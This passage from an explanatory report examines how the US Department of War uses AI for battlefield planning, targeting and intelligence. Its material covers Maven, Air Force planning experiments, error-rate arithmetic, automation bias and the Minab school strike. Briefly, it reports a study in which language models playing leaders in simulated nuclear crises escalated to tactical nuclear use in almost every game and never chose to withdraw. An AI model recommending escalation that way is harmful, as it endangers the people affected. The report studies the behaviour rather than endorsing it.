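A model with the brigade's plan and a terrain map might have suggested the same steps, so the example doesn't show a fixed limit on what AI can do. But someone would still have had to weigh the risk of killing relief workers against the risk of letting an enemy column through. The U.S. Army assigns that judgment to the commander, and its manual describes the experience and intuition behind it as "the purview of individuals, not technology". Software won't remove the uncertainty either. In a pamphlet from the 2000s, TRADOC, the Army's training and doctrine command, predicted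 that even well-connected commanders would have "more data and less information than one would like".

### The strategy's three areas

The May release placed the agreements within the department's AI Acceleration Strategy, which covers warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations. The strategy aims to strengthen battlefield decisions, convert intelligence data quickly and modernize daily work, according to the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The strategy's seven projects are divided among the three areas.

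| Area | Projects | A documented use of AI in this area |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge (new ways of fighting), Agent Network (battle management), Ender's Foundry (simulation) | Maven's support for US strikes in the war with Iran |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal (turning technical intelligence into weapons), Project Grant (deterrence) | Software that flags objects in drone and satellite imagery for analysts |
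| Enterprise | GenAI.mil, Enterprise Agents (office workflows) | Army doctrine writers' use of approved AI tools |

The uses in the last column fit the areas but did not necessarily come from the named projects. Maven appears in two areas because its use expanded. It began as a way to speed up intelligence analysis and later spread to targeting, logistics and disaster relief, according to War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication.

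The department now treats Maven as a central part of command. In a March 2026 memo that CSIS quotes, Deputy Secretary Feinberg called for "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of a wider effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services and with allies. The Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that this effort still lacked a guiding framework and a way to track progress toward concrete goals.

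The enterprise example comes from the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate, which prepares the Army's dictionary. The directorate has trained all its members to use approved AI tools and is working on one specifically for doctrine writers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*. Drafting a manual also requires synthesis, but a writer usually has time to find and correct a mistake.

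The Department of War supported its May announcement with the claim that GenAI.mil users are "cutting many tasks from months to days". GenAI.mil is an unclassified enterprise platform, so even if the claim is true, it provides very little evidence about whether a model helps a commander understand a battle.

### Where advice becomes target selection

The Department of War describes Agent Network as decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, so what the department calls "decision support" extends to the use of weapons.

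Maven already connects these steps. In official demonstrations, a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the effects. Al-Monitor reported that an official in one demonstration described Maven as "magically" turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said that people previously did this in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. The manual process was slow, but each handover probably gave someone a chance to question the target.

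Software that draws a box around a truck only describes an image. A label calling the truck a probable enemy vehicle is a claim that someone may act on. If the software then picks three recommended targets from 400 detections and ranks the truck third, it largely determines what the officer will consider. The officer still makes the formal choice, but may never look at the other 397 vehicles or at the evidence that the third is a relief truck.

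US policy mainly distinguishes weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment for both kinds, but this does not mean that a person must approve every target. Software that recommends a target and waits for an order would not normally make a weapon autonomous under this definition, even if its recommendation strongly influences the operator.

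The law of war still applies to the attack itself. Proportionality, as the U.S. Army defines it, forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". A commander who attacked the 13 vehicles near the bridge could not show that the attack was proportionate by citing a model's summary. Under Army doctrine, commanders may delegate authority but remain accountable for what their command does.

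These rules set no minimum time or amount of evidence for a decision. An officer who approves 80 targets in an hour averages 45 seconds on each, which is enough to confirm that a box contains a vehicle but not to call an aid organization. In its doctrine, the Army also teaches commanders to act on incomplete information and to decide faster than their opponents.

The department could better assess this judgment by recording how often officers reject recommendations. A rejection rate of one in a thousand could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it carefully. To find out which, trainers could put known mistakes into exercises, such as a relief convoy mislabeled as military, and count how many the officers catch.

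## How well do AI models do this work?

In Air Force experiments in 2025, AI tools planned much faster than human staff, and the best of them also made better plans. Much less is public about how accurate the military's AI is in real operations, and the Pentagon appears to have published nothing on how well ChatGPT or Grok work on classified networks. Officials who call the tools useful usually cite their speed, which is easier to measure than accuracy.

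### "Months to days"

The May release did not specify which tasks GenAI.mil users were cutting "from months to days" or who had timed them. Emil Michael came closest to giving an example in June, when, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he described a user drafting an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200.

For one person, 200 hours is five weeks of work, so the example roughly fits the claim. But Michael was illustrating what users tell him, and a draft still needs checking. If two officials each spent an eight-hour day checking it, the total would be 21 hours. The saving would still be very large, at about 90% instead of 97.5%. Michael also said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", but three months later his own deputy put near-daily use at about half a million, so his figures call for some caution.

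The two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September gave more mixed assessments. One, who makes staff run every product through AI partly to force them to learn, called the technology "not perfect". The other, who is far more productive with Claude at home, warned the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey".

That official's figures, 20 minutes at home and four hours at work, differ by a factor of twelve. They are one person's estimate and concern an unclassified platform, but a classified network probably restricts connections to other software at least as much. Even a very good model could therefore save its users little time there.

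### The Air Force's planning experiments

The best comparisons between people and machines come from three Air Force experiments in 2025 called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' proposed plans, or "courses of action", with those of military staff.

| Experiment | Human staff | AI tools | Quality of the AI plans |
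|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | No time published with the result | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accounts differ |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool |

In DASH-2, the tools matched aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the plans would not have worked, according to Major General Robert Claude. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, which made them harder for a reviewer to catch than absurd ones. The companies had only two weeks to write their software, and Claude expected later versions to do better.

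The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is more favorable, describing accuracy as "on par with human performance". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also notes the difference in tone. Both accounts could be true if the human plans had flaws too. The Air Force adds that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

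The number of solutions is a poor measure of usefulness. The 6,000 solutions to 20 problems come to 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 90 of those would be flawed, and somebody would have to find out which. A commander can carry out only one plan, so the 200th option adds very little.

DASH-3, held that September, produced the most impressive result. Tools from six companies competed with American, Canadian and British personnel on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said his team saw no hallucinations (made-up facts). The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes.

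Ohlund qualified the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately given the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages to read beforehand, but people, unlike the software, forgot parts of it when they had to decide quickly.

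The 97% figure is for the best of six tools. Its developers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. The Air Force graded the plans itself. It did not name the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether the May agreements cover any of their models. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan people can execute.

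DASH-3 is good evidence that software can plan quickly and well from clean, undisputed data, but much weaker evidence about data synthesis. The planners received tables listing each missile's chance of success, whereas an analyst with twelve reports about a bridge has to work out which are true. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was skeptical at first but later called the AI's work "a solid starting point", which seems a fair description of what the experiment supports.

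### Fewer people for the same work

Maven's supporters most often cite *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff and is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

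A hundredfold cut in staff is striking even if the true figure is much lower. But the research team was studying how the corps built the system, which it did by interviewing soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watching one exercise. It did not run a controlled trial, and an exercise against practice targets is easier than a war. The comparison also measures efficiency, so it doesn't show how often either cell chose the wrong target.

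Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting decisions not to strike. If 20 people split these equally, each would make 50 decisions, or one every 72 seconds.

According to CSIS, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models then made it another five times faster. Nobody has published the measurements behind either number.

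The Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The vision models have very probably improved since then. Soldiers also told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it.

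People who think the gains are real reasonably respond to the accuracy figures by pointing out that often no analyst would have looked at the images at all. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. A detector that is right 60% of the time may be poor compared with an analyst, but it is useful if nobody would otherwise watch the video. This argument is strongest for using models to decide where people should look, and it doesn't justify skipping human review.

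### Long and conflicting documents

Language models are also less accurate when they search a long text for something worded differently from the question. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as which character had been to Dresden, when the text said only that someone lived next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 99.3% right with short texts but 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens, roughly 24,000 words.

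Models also make mistakes when their sources contradict each other. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) used questions whose retrieved documents mixed ambiguous names, false statements and irrelevant text. Meta's Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, gave exactly the right set of answers only about a third of the time.

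Both models are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 would surely do better. The tests are still a useful guide to what the department should measure, because military reports often describe one place in several ways and contradict each other.

A model that scores well on a public test may still do worse on classified data. The test questions, or close copies, may have been in its training data. Secret reports use abbreviations and formats that are rare on the public web, and some are written to deceive the reader. The version on a closed network may also be months older than the one tested, and it can use only documents the user is allowed to read.

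Testing a model on classified material is also difficult, because a test needs correct answers and analysts may never learn whether an assessment was right. Evaluators could use old cases with known outcomes, provided the model's training data did not cover them. Even the Air Force used unclassified stand-in data for DASH-3, since getting new software approved for the real networks might have taken months.

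The difference could also go the other way, because Maven's records follow an agreed format and a model may handle them more easily than messy web pages. Nobody without access to the classified networks can say which effect is larger.

### What a small error rate does

Suppose a model writes a daily digest with 200 factual statements, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is:

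1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

A model that is right 99% of the time would make an average of two errors per digest. Few digests would be entirely correct, and readers wouldn't know which statements to doubt.

Links to the sources make errors much faster to find, though they don't lower the error rate. If a reader needs five minutes to track down the report behind each statement, checking all 200 statements in the digest takes nearly 17 hours. With a link to the exact passage, each check might take 30 seconds, or 100 minutes in total. In practice, a reader would probably check only the 20 statements that affect a decision, which would take ten minutes.

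A second automatic check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the model. If it catches 90% of errors, each statement's error rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of any error in the digest falls to 18%. If it catches only half, because both models misread the same abbreviation, the chance is still 63%. These figures exclude omissions, which no check of the written statements would find.

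Rare targets cause a different problem. Say 20 of 10,000 sites hold missile launchers. A detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other sites:

- 20 × 0.95 = 19 launchers found
- 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false reports

Only about 9% of the 219 reports are correct, even though the detector sounds accurate. The table shows what happens when a person or a program checks them.

| Check on the reports | Launchers kept | False reports left | Share correct |
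|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| Equally good detector with independent errors | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Detector that makes the same mistakes | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| People who are right 84% of the time | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| People who approve everything | 19 | 200 | 9% |

The 84% is based on the Pentagon's old figure for analysts and the assumption that they recognize launchers and harmless sites equally well. An independent check might use radar if the detector used photographs. Running the same model twice on the same picture would provide almost no check.

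The detector is still very useful for choosing which sites people examine. At five minutes a site, they would need about 830 hours to examine all 10,000 but only 18 hours for the 219. However, each extra check also discards some real launchers, and a commander who is worried about an attack may prefer more false alarms. Given these numbers, the detector's output would be a very poor list of bombing targets.

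### Over-trust and simulated crises

Human review improves the results only if reviewers sometimes disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment that measured it in 9,000 adults in nine countries, who did an identification task with advice from a person or an AI. (Kahn is the former Pentagon adviser who commented on the May agreements.) People with the least experience of AI were slightly too skeptical of it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias leveled off among those who knew most.

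The participants were members of the public doing a simple task, so the experiment can't show how a trained targeting officer behaves. But it suggests that a short introductory course could produce the riskiest users, who like the tool but don't know enough to doubt it. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training on GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop. Testing them on examples where the model is wrong would be worthwhile.

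People may be less likely to catch a tool's errors as the tool becomes more accurate. A reviewer who sees 200 false reports for every 19 true ones will soon learn to be suspicious. But an officer whose planning tool is right 97% of the time sees a bad plan only about once in every 33, and may well have stopped checking by then.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is expert opinion rather than a measurement.

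Models may also favor some kinds of advice over others. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three leading models played opposing national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. They used tactical nuclear weapons in almost every game. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give in, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence.

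Games in which a model plays a president are more relevant to models that draft options for a staff than to models that summarize patrol reports. Nobody has proposed giving a model control of nuclear weapons, but a model asked for five options might list five ways to attack. Evaluators could check for this by counting how often a model proposes waiting, negotiating or pulling back when experts think it should.

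### AI in the Iran campaign

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the largest known use of these tools. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before.

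These figures show that the campaign was fast and that AI had a part in it, but not how accurate it was. Even a 1% error rate would mean 130 mistaken targets. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, while The New York Times and others documented destroyed civilian facilities.

Accounts conflict on how much AI decided. Michael said in June that a sophisticated group of people draws up the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps decide when to strike. Klare writes that Maven with Claude can generate and rank target lists itself, and The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Former officials gave an account closer to Michael's in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said fixed sites come from a list people have compiled over decades, and that AI is mostly used to find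 unknown or moving targets.

Part of this conflict may be about wording. If people put a building in the database years ago and Maven then placed it near the top of the list on the day, one official might say that a person chose the target and another that the software suggested it. The distinction matters because an officer who sees a site on a ranked list may assume that somebody has checked it recently.

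Speed has also not ended the war. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), but Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism is of strategy more than of the software, but the campaign also exposed gaps in longer-term planning, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

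### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170, most of them children.

The evidence that the missiles were American is very strong. According to Just Security, fragments and footage point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other country in the conflict is known to operate. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had not directly accepted blame by July. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November.

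Most accounts of the cause rest on unnamed officials. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled the school as a military target. The school had been fenced off from the neighboring base between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and brightly painted walls. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed the changes years earlier, but the note was lost because the military's systems were not connected.

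A more serious allegation is that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that officials did this for "expediency", although the software for developing targets displayed alerts. The department's findings might confirm or refute this.

AI's role in the Minab strike remains disputed. Officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and Albergotti's sources agreed. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be right. If the database listed the school as a military building, software that relied on it would have recommended the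 school, passing on an error the AI didn't make.

Albergotti argues that more AI might have prevented the strike. Software could have compared old and new satellite photos, and Reuters found the school in ordinary business listings. Central Command seems to have drawn a similar lesson. It worked with Palantir and the Maven office on dozens of changes that help Maven flag inconsistencies and signs of civilian use, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still can't correct the official databases.

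Checking old targets may be one of the best uses for these models, because a false alarm wastes only some of an analyst's time. But if CNN's sources are right, people overrode warnings the system had already produced, so more warnings wouldn't fix the problem. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

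Maven's early use in Somalia also offers little support for the idea that AI targeting spares civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced harm there, and harm increased. Maven did not necessarily cause the increase, since the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

### Official evaluations

The Pentagon's independent inspector general has evaluated Maven in the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (Department of War OIG, February 2026). The report is classified, including its one recommendation, and the office has not released a redacted version. An earlier evaluation, from 2024, is public, but it covered only AI strategy and policy and left the products for a possible later review.

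According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office's April 2025 report on connecting sensors and commanders found duplicated work among the services and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned", besides the missing framework. If awareness is still limited, one service could repeat a mistake that another found in an experiment like DASH.

The department's office for independent operational testing has fewer people to do this work. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut staff, and the changes affected oversight of 173 weapons programs, Legis1 reports. In July, Warren asked how the department validates the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information.

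On 29 June the Department of War's inspector general began another review, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), which covers the Maven recommendation. Its stated aim is to find out which recommendations from five earlier reports are still open, so it may not measure how well any model performs.
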